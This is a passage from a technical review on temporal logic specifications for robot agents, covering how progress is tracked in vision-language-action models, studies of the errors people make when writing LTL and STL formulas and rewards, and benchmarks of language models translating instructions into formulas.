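Neither Logic-VLA nor TL-VLA uses an automaton while the robot is acting. The formula given to the network doesn't change during the task, and the network has to infer how much of the task is done from its observations.

For the coffee robot, this brings back the problem on square (4, 6), where it should turn left if it has no coffee and go down if it has some. A network that receives only the current camera image can distinguish these two situations when the cup is visible, but not otherwise.

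Often the scene does show what has been done. On LIBERO-Mem, a set of ten simulated tasks with several stages, TL-VLA succeeded in 65 percent of 200 trials without any memory of earlier images, compared with 45 percent for a model given instructions in ordinary language. Most of the gain came from two tasks in which the arm had to rearrange bowls using an empty plate, where success rose from 5 to 60 percent and from 0 to 55 percent. The formula stated the order of the moves, and the positions of the bowls helped show which move came next.

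Memory still helped in *GraF-VTA*, where Liu and colleagues gave their planner one earlier set of camera images in addition to the current one. The share of Panda tasks it solved within 256 attempts rose from 54 to 62 percent. They also added an encoding of the formula's automaton, always in its initial state, but the overall success rate did not change. They acknowledge that neither addition fully tracks the robot's progress.

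Parac, Ardon and colleagues tested how much it helps to track progress outside the network. They gave a vision-language model shuffled images from runs of the task "reach a triangle, then a circle", and asked it to estimate how far the task had progressed in each image. The correlation between its estimates and the true order of the images was 0.54, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation rose to 0.99 when they used labels to split each run at the moment the agent reached the triangle and had the model judge the two parts separately.

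A network that tracks task progress itself needs no labels while the robot acts, so a single false alarm cannot put it irreversibly in the wrong state. But its errors are harder to find, because a vision-language-action model has no automaton state to inspect. If an automaton is in Carrying while the robot's gripper is empty, an operator can see that something has gone wrong and where. Moving the formula into the network also does not remove the need for labels if the operator wants a run-time monitor.

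*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) keeps the formula outside the network. A language model writes an STL formula for the instruction, and a program splits it into subtasks, each of which retains the requirements that apply throughout. A conventional motion planner carries out the subtasks, taking the robustness score into account when choosing movements. A monitor calculates the same score during the run and calls the language model again when a requirement fails or time runs out.

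On 49 simulated tasks with added requirements, such as keeping out of a region or waiting for a set time, STeP completed the task without a violation in 80 percent of cases. SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model, did so in 14 percent, and a version of STeP without the formula did so in 20 percent. But in these simulations STeP read the positions of all objects directly from the simulator, so its labels were correct, while SmolVLA relied on images. On the benchmark's ordinary tasks, STeP reached 82 percent and π0.5 reached 97 percent.

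Torshizi and colleagues also ran STeP on a real robot arm, using a depth camera and an image model to locate objects. It did better than the version without the formula in all four kinds of task, by up to 45 percentage points. In a separate test, a ketchup bottle kept a drawer from closing. The record of robustness scores showed that the drawer was stuck at the same distance from closed, and the language model could use this to work out that the bottle had to be removed first. STeP closed the drawer in 11 of 20 trials with the record and in 4 of 20 without it. STeP can only use propositions and skills from a fixed library, so a programmer must still add any new kind of fact that a task needs.

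## What people get wrong when they read and write temporal logic

An agent that follows formulas perfectly will also follow wrong ones. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began to study how often people write wrong formulas after two of the team attended a research talk on robot planning. The speaker's brief introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although some of the audience knew the logic.

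### Four rounds of questions

The study *Little Tricky Logic* had four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students on an applied logic course set each other questions and answered them, which exposed mistakes that experts might not have thought to test for. The most revealing questions then went to 57 students on the next year's course, to 29 researchers who had seen LTL before, and finally to 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Most of the 29 researchers worked in formal methods, and three worked in robotics.

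Participants translated English sentences into LTL, explained LTL formulas in English, and judged whether a trace satisfied a formula. The tasks were small, and most concerned a panel with red, green and blue lights. A typical sentence was "The Red light cannot stay on for three states in a row".

Greenman and colleagues found that both students and researchers made mistakes most often when writing formulas. The students got 47 percent of their formulas wrong in both the second and fourth rounds, and the researchers got 28 percent wrong. Explaining formulas in English was easier, with error rates of 23 to 24 percent for the students and 15 percent for the researchers. Judging traces was easier still. The study classified 64 errors in 513 answers from 57 students, and 4 errors in 116 answers from the researchers.

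People had already made mistakes on these questions in the first round, so an average sentence of this length would probably cause fewer errors. But most robot tasks are more complicated than these sentences, and the people who write them also have to work out what they want before they can translate it.

### The same mistakes in the coffee task

Suppose someone wants the robot to fetch coffee and then go to the office, but writes F c ∧ F o instead of F(c ∧ F o). In the study's terms this is a "bad state index" error, which is a correct condition applied at the wrong moment. If the robot is two steps from the office and the coffee machine is six steps beyond it, visiting the office and then the machine takes 8 steps, while fetching the coffee and coming back takes 14. An agent that has learned to finish quickly will pass through the office and stop at the machine, and its automaton will accept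 the run. If the machine were on the way to the office, the agent would deliver the coffee correctly under the same formula, so a trial run in that building wouldn't reveal the mistake.

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always" (G). For "deliver coffee and stay off the carpet", someone might write F(c ∧ F o) ∧ ¬k. Without G, ¬k ("not on the carpet") applies only to the first step, so a robot that starts on bare floor satisfies it and can cross the carpet later. People also left out "eventually" (F), but that mistake is easier to notice. The formula c ∧ F o requires the robot to be at the coffee machine at the first step, so the task fails immediately if the robot starts anywhere else.

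"Until" misled people in two ways. Half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who thought aloud, believed that "φ until ψ" could be satisfied even if ψ never happened. Someone with this belief who doesn't care whether the robot ever goes to the office might write ¬k U o just to keep it off the carpet unless it has been there. The robot would then make an unwanted trip to the office. Other participants thought that φ had to become false when ψ became true. Read that way, ¬k U o would require the robot to step onto the carpet as it entered the office.

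Even researchers struggled to write a formula for "The Red light is on in exactly one state". This is the same task as visiting the petrol station exactly once, for which the correct formula is ¬p U (p ∧ X G ¬p). A common wrong answer was F(p ∧ X G ¬p), which requires a last visit but allows any number of earlier ones. People who write this seem to read "eventually" as "at the first moment when". Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper and in several talks.

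A few students and researchers wrote "x and y" when they meant "x and then y". In the coffee task, this could produce F(c ∧ o), which requires the robot to be in two places at once. A satisfiability check that accounts for the building would catch this formula. It would not catch F c ∧ F o or F(p ∧ X G ¬p), because these are reasonable tasks that another author might want.

### Experts and finite traces

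A 2024 follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected over 3,000 answers in five surveys across three years. Three surveys compared LTL with LTLf, the version for traces that end. Two of these went to students on a course about self-programming agents, and one went to attendees of a research symposium on finite-trace logics, some of whom passed it on to colleagues. The other two surveys covered only standard LTL. Students on an embedded systems course took one after reading about LTL in a textbook and the other after a lecture.

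The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Group | Judging traces | LTL to English | English to LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents course, 2023 (22 people) | 2 | 16 | 21 |
| Agents course, 2024 (18) | 3 | 16 | 25 |
| Symposium (24) | 8 | 20 | 34 |
| Embedded systems, before the lecture (31) | 27 | 48 | 66 |
| Embedded systems, after the lecture (24) | 20 | 39 | 63 |

Writing was again the hardest task in every group. Comparisons between groups are less reliable because the questions differed. The symposium group did worse than the students on the agents course, but those students had just studied the subject and answered the questions as homework, while the symposium group had 15 minutes. Only eleven of the symposium group said they knew LTLf well.

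Some of the new errors came from forgetting that a finite trace ends. One question asked what G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) means in LTLf. Seven answers said roughly that the red light goes off and comes back on, and that the trace needs at least three steps. But the formula requires another red light two steps after each one, so a finite trace can satisfy it only if the light is never red.

A formula of the same kind for the coffee robot is G(c → F(o ∧ F c)), which requires every coffee to be followed by a visit to the office and then by another coffee. On an infinite trace, a robot that fetches coffee once must keep returning to the office and fetching more coffee forever. On a finite trace, the last coffee can't be followed by another, so the robot can satisfy the formula only vacuously, by never fetching coffee.

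The "exactly once" mistake also returned, in 24 answers from 14 people. Eight of those answers came from the symposium group.

### Meaning that English leaves implied

Some of these errors may come from English rather than the logic. If someone says "get the coffee and go to the office", the listener understands that the coffee comes first, although "and" doesn't strictly mean that. Gordon, in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* (2025), looked for this kind of implied meaning in the wrong formulas that the 29 researchers and 11 students wrote for the 2022 study. He linked it to 12 of the researchers' 15 mistakes and 12 of the students' 25.

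Most of these cases involved sentences that can describe either a habit or a single occasion. "When the robot has coffee, it goes to the office" could be a standing rule, G(c → F o), or a remark about one trip. Participants who left out the G may have read it as a remark about one trip. In other cases, participants seem to have expected the right-hand side of "and" or "if … then" to apply one step later, as it often does in a story.

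Gordon worked alone and chose his categories while reading the mistakes he was classifying, and the data can't rule out that some were simple slips. But Greenman and colleagues had already reworded their sentences to remove ambiguity, and people seldom word instructions to a robot that carefully.

Replacing the symbols with English words can cause more mistakes. In the 2022 study, the students used a language with "after" in place of X. Some of them put it between two conditions, as in "red after not red", which is natural in English. The language accepted this but gave it a different meaning, so the students got no error message. The course later switched to "next_state", and the developers of the language agreed to change how it treats conditions separated only by spaces.

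### Judging a finished formula

Supporters of formal specifications often say that people can read them and so check what an agent will do. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence of this in papers published from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that claimed temporal logic specifications were interpretable. Three cited research on how people understand things, but none used that research in its method, and none tested its claim on anyone other than its authors.

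Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment with 62 adults, mostly members of the public, with some from formal methods research groups. After a tutorial and practice questions, each person judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case had a starting map and an STL specification limiting how the blue team could move. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the stationary red players. Participants had to say whether every allowed plan would win, some allowed plan would lose, or no plan could satisfy the specification.

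They were right 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing randomly among the three answers would give 33 percent. But half the specifications in the pool were good, so someone who approved every specification without reading it would have scored about 50 percent.

Participants approved specifications too readily. They were usually right about good specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. A reader who checks F c ∧ F o this way will picture the robot fetching coffee and walking to the office, and see nothing wrong. Siu and colleagues found a similar bias when they reanalysed the 2022 trace questions. Participants had more trouble recognising traces that violated a formula than traces that satisfied it.

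The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score higher. However, they were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence is a poor guide for anyone relying on their approval.

Each specification appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. To approve a specification, a reader has to consider every run it allows, which is hard in any notation.

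Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to make people consider more runs. Their 55 participants each approved or rejected ten specifications for a simpler game. One group just answered. A second group had to draw three winning paths before approving a specification, or one losing path before rejecting it. A third group did the same, and a program checked that each path satisfied the specification.

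The three groups scored 62, 66 and 67 percent, compared with 50 for guessing. The differences weren't significant, but with only about 45 people, the comparison could easily have missed a ten-point improvement. The task also didn't fully guard against hasty approval, because someone who wrongly believed a specification was good could complete it by drawing three more paths that confirmed that belief.

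### Aids for authors

People can avoid some errors by using patterns, which are ready-made formulas researchers have collected for common requirements, instead of writing every formula from scratch. Menghi and others based their patterns on hundreds of ordinary-language descriptions of robot missions, and Greenman and colleagues suggest that a pattern for visiting places in a strict order could prevent the "exactly once" mistake. People still have to choose the right pattern, and two patterns can differ as subtly as two formulas. Greenman and colleagues also point out that work on patterns, new notations and error checkers mostly doesn't study what people misunderstand.

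Teaching probably helps, though the evidence is indirect. When the 2023 students on the agents course took the LTL test from the earlier study as homework, 92 percent of their answers were correct. They had a different teacher and university from the students in that study, so the teaching may not be the only reason. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, turned the catalogue of errors into an online tutor that gives learners practice and adapts to their mistakes.

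Other tools show writers what their formula allows. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a graphical editor that produces example signals for a formula so that the writer can compare them with what they had in mind and revise the formula. Its developers used it to write formulas for dangerous traffic situations and found it useful even though they knew logic well, but they offer no evidence beyond their own experience.

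*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a program that removes the need to write a formula. The program starts with ten example traces that the user has marked as acceptable or not, and lists the formulas up to a certain size that are consistent with those labels. It then finds a trace that satisfies one of these formulas but not another, and asks the user whether the trace is acceptable. For example, the trace {o}, {c} satisfies F c ∧ F o but not F(c ∧ F o), so the program asks whether the robot may visit the office first and then end at the coffee machine. After each answer, the program removes every formula that is inconsistent with it.

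The program found all 36 target formulas, with fewer than seven questions on average after the first ten traces. But the "user" was a simulation that always answered correctly. A person who gives one wrong answer removes the formula they want from the list. With 16 answers and a 5 percent chance of error in each, this would happen in more than half of sessions. Still, users compare each trace with what they want rather than with a formula, which may be easier than the tasks in the other studies. An earlier tool by Gavran and others also asks people to judge robot behaviours, after they have supplied a description and one example.

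Drawing a task as a reward machine might also expose some mistakes. In a diagram of F c ∧ F o, one arrow leaves the starting state for coffee and another for the office. Someone who meant "coffee, then office" might notice the second arrow and realize that the formula lets the agent visit the office first. None of these studies tested reward machines on people. The nearest evidence is from Siu and colleagues' experiment, where decision trees didn't help. Diagrams also grow quickly, and a drawing of the 656-state automaton from DeepLTL's tests would be too large to inspect usefully.

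Language models can translate an ordinary sentence into a temporal logic formula, but someone then has to judge whether the formula is right, and participants in Siu and colleagues' study found that very difficult.

### How often people get numeric rewards wrong

The usual alternative to a formula is a hand-written reward, and people get those wrong too. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent. Most were doctoral students. The agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Its task was to be hungry for as few of 200 steps as possible.

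Participants had to choose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple correct answer was to give 1 whenever the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available learning algorithms could learn from this reward, but 97 percent of the participants added extra rewards or penalties to guide the agent.

Fifty-three percent submitted a reward whose best policy failed in at least one layout of the grid. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the rewards worked, compared with 47 percent when they were in opposite corners. As with the coffee robot that collected cups forever, the same reward could produce good behaviour in one layout and bad behaviour in another.

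One participant ranked the four situations from best to worst, giving a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step. Like this participant, 83 percent described ranking how good each situation was. Only 30 percent mentioned that rewards add up over time, and Booth and colleagues identify the failure to consider this as the main cause of the faulty rewards.

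The participants could train agents, see how they did and revise the numbers, and on average they tried about four rewards. Practitioners usually work this way. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 percent of 24 experts had designed their latest reward by trial and error, and *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams that described their process did the same. Trial and error can also tie a reward to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the submitted one with some standard algorithm.

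Some newer tools are meant to detect such faults earlier. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a score for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between sets of runs, though the score is only as reliable as those preferences.

The 53 percent of rewards that were faulty can't be fairly compared with the 28 to 34 percent of formulas that researchers got wrong. The reward designers had to specify a whole task, and one bad layout was enough for their reward to count as faulty, whereas the formula writers translated single sentences. The reward designers could also experiment with an agent, while the formula writers had no tools. A fair comparison would give similar people the same task in both forms, which none of these studies did. The results still show that experienced people often make mistakes with either method, so errors in writing formulas aren't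 in themselves a reason to prefer numeric rewards.

There also seems to be no study in which people wrote specifications for a trained agent and then watched what it did. Booth and colleagues came close for rewards, but their participants had to train a new agent after every change. With an agent that accepts new formulas, an author could see the result of F c ∧ F o within minutes, and would easily notice a robot standing at the coffee machine with a full cup. It is unknown whether people would catch most of their mistakes this way. A test would need several floor plans, because if the coffee machine is on the way to the office, the robot would deliver the coffee despite the mistake, and the author would have no reason to recheck the formula.

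## Tests of machine translation from ordinary language

People often write formulas badly, so a language model could write them instead. The user says "bring coffee to the office and keep off the carpet", and the model translates this into a formula or a reward machine, which the trained agent carries out without the user having to read any logic.

The model must match the user's words to propositions. "Coffee" maps to c and "the office" to o, but the user might say "my desk" instead of "the office", and no proposition covers a request not to spill. The model must also get the temporal structure right, writing F(c ∧ F o) to keep the visits in order, because F c ∧ F o allows either order. Finally, it must decide what the sentence leaves open, such as whether the robot may cross the carpet on its way home.

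### Two designs from 2023

Lang2LTL, which shares some authors with LTL-Transfer, handles the propositions separately from the structure of the sentence. A language model picks out the phrases that refer to places. The program matches each phrase to a landmark the robot knows and replaces it with a placeholder, so "go to the office after the coffee machine" becomes "go to B after A". A second model translates this into F(A ∧ F B), and the program then replaces A and B with the propositions for the coffee machine and the office. "Go to the pharmacy after the bank" also becomes "go to B after A", so the second model has to learn the pattern only once.

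Even the replacement step can introduce errors. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model was supposed to copy the sentence with stand-ins but dropped the word "eventually". The paper's system, GraFT, uses a smaller network that can only label each word as part of a numbered proposition or of none, so it can't change the wording.

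nl2spec, by Matthias Cosler, Christopher Hahn and others, brings in the user. Along with the formula, the language model lists which piece of the sentence it turned into which piece of logic, for example "keep off the carpet" into G ¬k. A user who doesn't mind the robot crossing the carpet after the delivery can correct that one entry, and the model then rewrites the whole formula.

*LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) repeats nl2spec's results on 36 hard sentences. With OpenAI's Codex model, nl2spec translated 16 sentences correctly at first and 31 after user corrections. With GPT-3.5, it translated 12 correctly at first and 21 after corrections. A translation counted as correct if it matched what an expert had meant. The results therefore show how much corrections help once someone has spotted a mistake, but not how often an ordinary user would spot one.

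### Accuracies from 15 to 97 percent

More recent tests of general-purpose models have produced very different figures. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) used requirements from thirteen fields, including aerospace and medical devices, each with a list of what its propositions mean. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used 112 requirements collected from two spacecraft systems. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 requirements chosen from ordinary software documents, and each model translated each requirement five times.

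In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, generating formulas, turning them into stilted English with fixed rules, and having language models reword the result. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) ran once each on three sets of sentences in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*. The two models scored within three percentage points of each other on every set.

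| Test | Sentences | Best general-purpose model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schön and colleagues, mine rover commands | 599 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 97% |
| Schön and colleagues, commands with new places and objects | 678 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa, software requirements | 15 | GPT 5.2 | 83% |
| Schön and colleagues, nested formulas | 1,992 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 74% |
| Bayat and colleagues, generated formulas | 5,900 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% |
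| Ma and colleagues, spacecraft requirements | 112 | GPT-4o | 44% |
| Quansah and Bonnah, thirteen fields | about 21,900 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% |

The two lowest figures come from models released in 2024, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do. But the age of the models can't explain all of the variation, since the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 alone range from 74 to 97 percent.

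Much of the remaining difference in results comes from how difficult the tests are. The formulas in Bayat and colleagues' test have up to 80 symbols and nine layers of temporal operators, and every model did worse as the formulas grew. The spacecraft requirements average 44 words and word fragments, compared with 15 in the usual academic test sets. Of the spacecraft requirements, 63 percent nest one condition inside another, compared with 10 percent in the academic sets.

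Translation is also more accurate when the formulas appeared in the training data. GraFT scored above 99 percent on three academic collections, but these contain only 39, 142 and 188 different formulas, so its training data probably included nearly all of them. When English and colleagues trained it on two collections and tested it on the third, it scored between 21 and 63 percent. In that experiment it also scored only 48 to 73 percent on the collections it had trained on, so unfamiliar formulas can't be the only cause of the drop.

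How a test treats propositions also matters. The mine rover has a fixed list of 36 propositions, and the translator only has to choose among them. In Quansah and Bonnah's test, the general-purpose models often used names that didn't match the supplied list or invented new ones. Newcomb and Ochoa let the models define their own propositions. A program can't then compare the result with a reference formula, because the two may use different names for the same proposition, such as "has_coffee" and "c". Newcomb and Ochoa therefore judged all 450 formulas by hand.

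Even with agreed names, researchers have to decide what counts as correct. For "the system shall eventually reach a safe state", one reference formula is G F safe, which requires the system to be safe infinitely often. A model that wrote F safe, the more literal reading, was marked wrong. Andresel and colleagues added their own aids to a small open model and tested it on nl2spec's 36 sentences. It scored 50 percent when only the expert's reading counted and 64 percent when they also accepted other plausible readings. Its score by the strict standard rose to 75 percent when the examples in its prompt included patterns from the test.

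The test sentences are often artificial. Reviewers rewrote 29 percent of the paraphrases in Bayat and colleagues' test, which raised the models' average score by about ten points. They reviewed only sentences that every model had got wrong, so the corrections could only raise the scores. A sentence made from a formula is also supposed to include everything the formula requires, but real users leave things out. Schön and colleagues note that instructions written by people are scarce.

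Newcomb and Ochoa conclude that current models are already accurate enough to be useful as assistants to someone who reviews the result. Their figures support using the models this way, but not without a reviewer, because even the best model got about one formula in six wrong on its first attempt.

### Limiting what the model can write

GPT-4o identified 98.5 percent of the propositions in the spacecraft requirements but composed only 44 percent of the formulas correctly. Ma and colleagues therefore built Req2LTL, a system in which a fixed program composes the formula. The language model first identifies the outermost condition, such as "always" or "in navigation mode", then splits the rest into smaller clauses until each states a single fact. The program converts the resulting tree into a formula. This raised accuracy to 88 percent, compared with 59 percent when the researchers asked the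 model for the whole tree in one step.

NeuroNL2LTL also writes in an intermediate language, a stylised English with phrases such as "eventually" and "in the next state", which a program converts to LTL. During training, the model earns a reward when the formula is well formed, can be satisfied and isn't true of every trace. Without these checks, the share of correct translations dropped from 28 to 18 percent, even though they don't compare the formula with the sentence.

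The translator that Schön and colleagues built is a classifier that answers fixed questions about a command, such as whether it requires visits, to which places and in what order, and whether it forbids any place. A program then assembles a formula from the answers, so the result is always well formed. For the coffee request, the answers would be "coffee machine, then office" and "carpet", and the program would assemble F(c ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬k. A translation takes about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a computer small enough for a robot to carry. The classifier scored 95 percent on the mine rover commands and 80 percent on the commands with new places.

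The questions also limit what a user can ask for. With only the patterns "visit" and "never enter", a user could not give the robot the task ¬k U (c ∧ (¬k U o)), which lets it cross the carpet once it has delivered the coffee. Someone has to foresee such a rule and add a question about it. For sentences that no list of questions covers, a second version builds the formula symbol by symbol from the outside in. It scored 66 percent on the nested formulas, 8 points below Claude Opus 5.5.

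### Wrong formulas that pass the checks

The satisfiability check and similar tests catch only some translation errors. In Quansah and Bonnah's experiment, the tests caught 28 percent of NeuroNL2LTL's wrong formulas. Those formulas were malformed, contradictory or true of every trace. The other wrong formulas were sensible but described a different task. Only about a third of the formulas that passed the tests were right.

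Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the undetected errors. In 41 of them, an operator covered the wrong part of the formula, and 28 involved confusing "until" with a related operator, such as weak "until", which doesn't require the second condition ever to come true. Students in the 2022 study made the same mistake.

One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allows manual override of a system except under two conditions. The models translated it correctly in 17 percent of attempts. A typical incorrect formula required override to be permitted whenever automatic mode was on and neither condition held. It didn't forbid override when one of the conditions held, so a system that wrongly permitted override could still satisfy it. The models also did badly on a rule that only the person who starts a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. They often translated just one half of the rule.

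A small change in wording can cause a translation error. Andresel and colleagues gave their system three requirements that contradict one another: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. A satisfiability check found the conflict. When they changed the second requirement to "requests are never granted", one version of the system translated each sentence correctly but joined them with "or" instead of "and". The combined formula could then be satisfied, so the check no longer found the conflict.

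### Reward machines from a description

In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a reward machine from a description of the task and an image of the environment. It also writes a labelling function in Python and a short instruction for each machine state. Over several rounds, a second model criticises the result and the first revises it. A person can act as the critic instead. This automates more than RM-VLM, in which experts wrote the machines and a model supplied only the labels.

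For the coffee task, the instruction might be "go to the coffee machine" in the Start state and "take the coffee to the office" in the Carrying state. Another network turns the current instruction into a list of numbers, which the policy takes as input along with its observations. Similar instructions get similar numbers, so training on picking up a red key can help the agent pick up a blue one, even in a different reward machine.

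GPT-4o wrote the reward machines for most of the experiments, and people had to correct some of them. In one task, the agent had to unlock a door and pick up a box, and the first machine had no arrow for dropping the key. This is like the coffee task having no way back from Carrying to Start after a spill. In the corrected machine, the agent gets a reward of 0.1 for picking up the key and loses 0.1 for dropping it, so it can't gain reward by doing both repeatedly, as the first section's coffee robot did with its cups.

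The other corrections concerned the rewards. One reward machine gave too few intermediate rewards for the agent to learn from. In the robot arm tasks, the first reward values led the arm to grasp an object but not move it, and a person had to adjust them. Choosing intermediate rewards well becomes a problem again when a language model is asked to supply them.

With the corrected machines, agents learned three long tasks in a grid of locked rooms on which all the other methods made no progress. An agent in a Minecraft-like world also learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond. These agents were tested on the tasks they had trained on. In the zero-shot test, an agent trained on two tasks, then received a new machine for a third whose steps resembled steps from the first two. It completed the third task without further training. This shows that the approach can work, but not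 how often it would succeed across many new tasks.

It is also unclear how often the machines are correct. For a further 1,000 tasks, a language model judged machines that other language models had written, with no human corrections. Larger models scored higher, but the judge may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the machine. The policy also reads ordinary language at each step. The machine's arrows have an exact meaning, but "go to the coffee machine, keeping off the carpet" and "go to the coffee machine, crossing the carpet" may be represented by nearly the same numbers.

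### Getting the user to confirm

With machine translation, users don't have to write a formula, but they still have to judge whether it is correct, which people do poorly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that researchers measure correctness against reference formulas or traces, which don't exist for a new domain. A user with a new request can only check the formula against what they meant.

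One remedy is back-translation, which turns the formula into English for the user to approve. Bayat and colleagues' system does this with fixed rules, so the English follows the formula exactly. A language model adds an explanation, but the user approves only the rule-based version. This is a sensible precaution, because a model that misinterpreted the request might describe its interpretation rather than the formula it produced. Quansah and Bonnah report that people found their system's explanations accurate and fluent, but give no figures. Neither result shows that users would reject a wrong formula.

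Back-translation may miss some errors, because it works best when a wrong formula produces English that sounds wrong. The faulty override formula would come back as "always, if automatic mode is on and neither condition holds, then override is permitted", which sounds like the original requirement. The formula F c ∧ F o would come back as "eventually coffee and eventually the office", which is close to what the user originally said.

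Users may find a question about a particular case easier to answer. LLMon, a 2025 system that Andresel and colleagues describe, generates several readings of a sentence and shows the user traces that satisfy one reading but not another. For the coffee request, it could ask whether the robot may deliver the coffee and then walk home over the carpet. The user doesn't need to know logic to answer, as with Roy and Huang's program.

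Generating several candidate formulas and asking about their differences can only decide between readings the model has thought of. On the override requirement, four of Newcomb and Ochoa's six models were wrong in all five attempts, so comparing the five candidates would not have found the right formula, and complete agreement among them would have been misleading. Disagreement is also hard to interpret without an equivalence check, because a model can write the same meaning in different ways. This is partly why GPT 5.2, the most accurate model on the first attempt, was the least consistent in its wording.

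The translator could also ask for help only when it is unsure. Bayat and colleagues mention a framework that does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning a model's confidence into a guarantee. Developers usually run the model on sentences with known answers, then set a confidence threshold so that the answers above it include the right one for, say, 95 percent of sentences. If only one formula clears the threshold for a new sentence, the robot uses it, and if several do, it asks for help.

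The 95 percent guarantee is an average and holds only for sentences like those used to set the threshold. If nine requests in ten are simple and the right formula is missing for 1 percent of them, it could be missing for 41 percent of the difficult ones without breaking the guarantee. When the robot asks the user to choose, it needs to present the choice in a form the user can judge.

### Following the sentence directly

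A model that translates a request correctly must have interpreted it, so it might as well control the robot itself. Translation also loses some information. For example, English and colleagues translate "go to the red room and push the box into the green room" as F(red_room ∧ F green_room). Unless "green_room" means that the box is there, a robot that enters the green room without the box satisfies this formula. A model that worked from the original sentence would still have the information about the box.

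The evidence doesn't settle whether translating requests into formal language works better than using ordinary language directly. Once trained on formulas, TL-VLA did better with them than with sentences. On the three locked-room tasks in *ARM-FM*, an agent that let a language model reason in words and choose each action made no progress, but the paper is from 2025 and newer models may do much better. None of these studies gave a strong current model the same requests in both forms and asked the users whether they got what they wanted.

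Translation has practical advantages. The large model has to run only once, before the robot starts, and a small policy can then control the robot. The formula also fixes one reading of the instruction in advance. A program can check whether the robot can carry out that reading in the building, and can monitor whether the robot follows it during the run.

The monitor would be useful even if the robot followed the sentence directly. A wrong formula would then raise a false alarm or miss a violation, but wouldn't send the robot to do the wrong task. If the robot walked home over the carpet and the monitor flagged a violation, someone could check that run to see whether the robot's behavior or the formula failed to match the request. This works only if the robot's mistakes differ from the formula's. If the same model controls the robot and writes the formula, it may misread the sentence the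 same way both times, and the monitor will report success.
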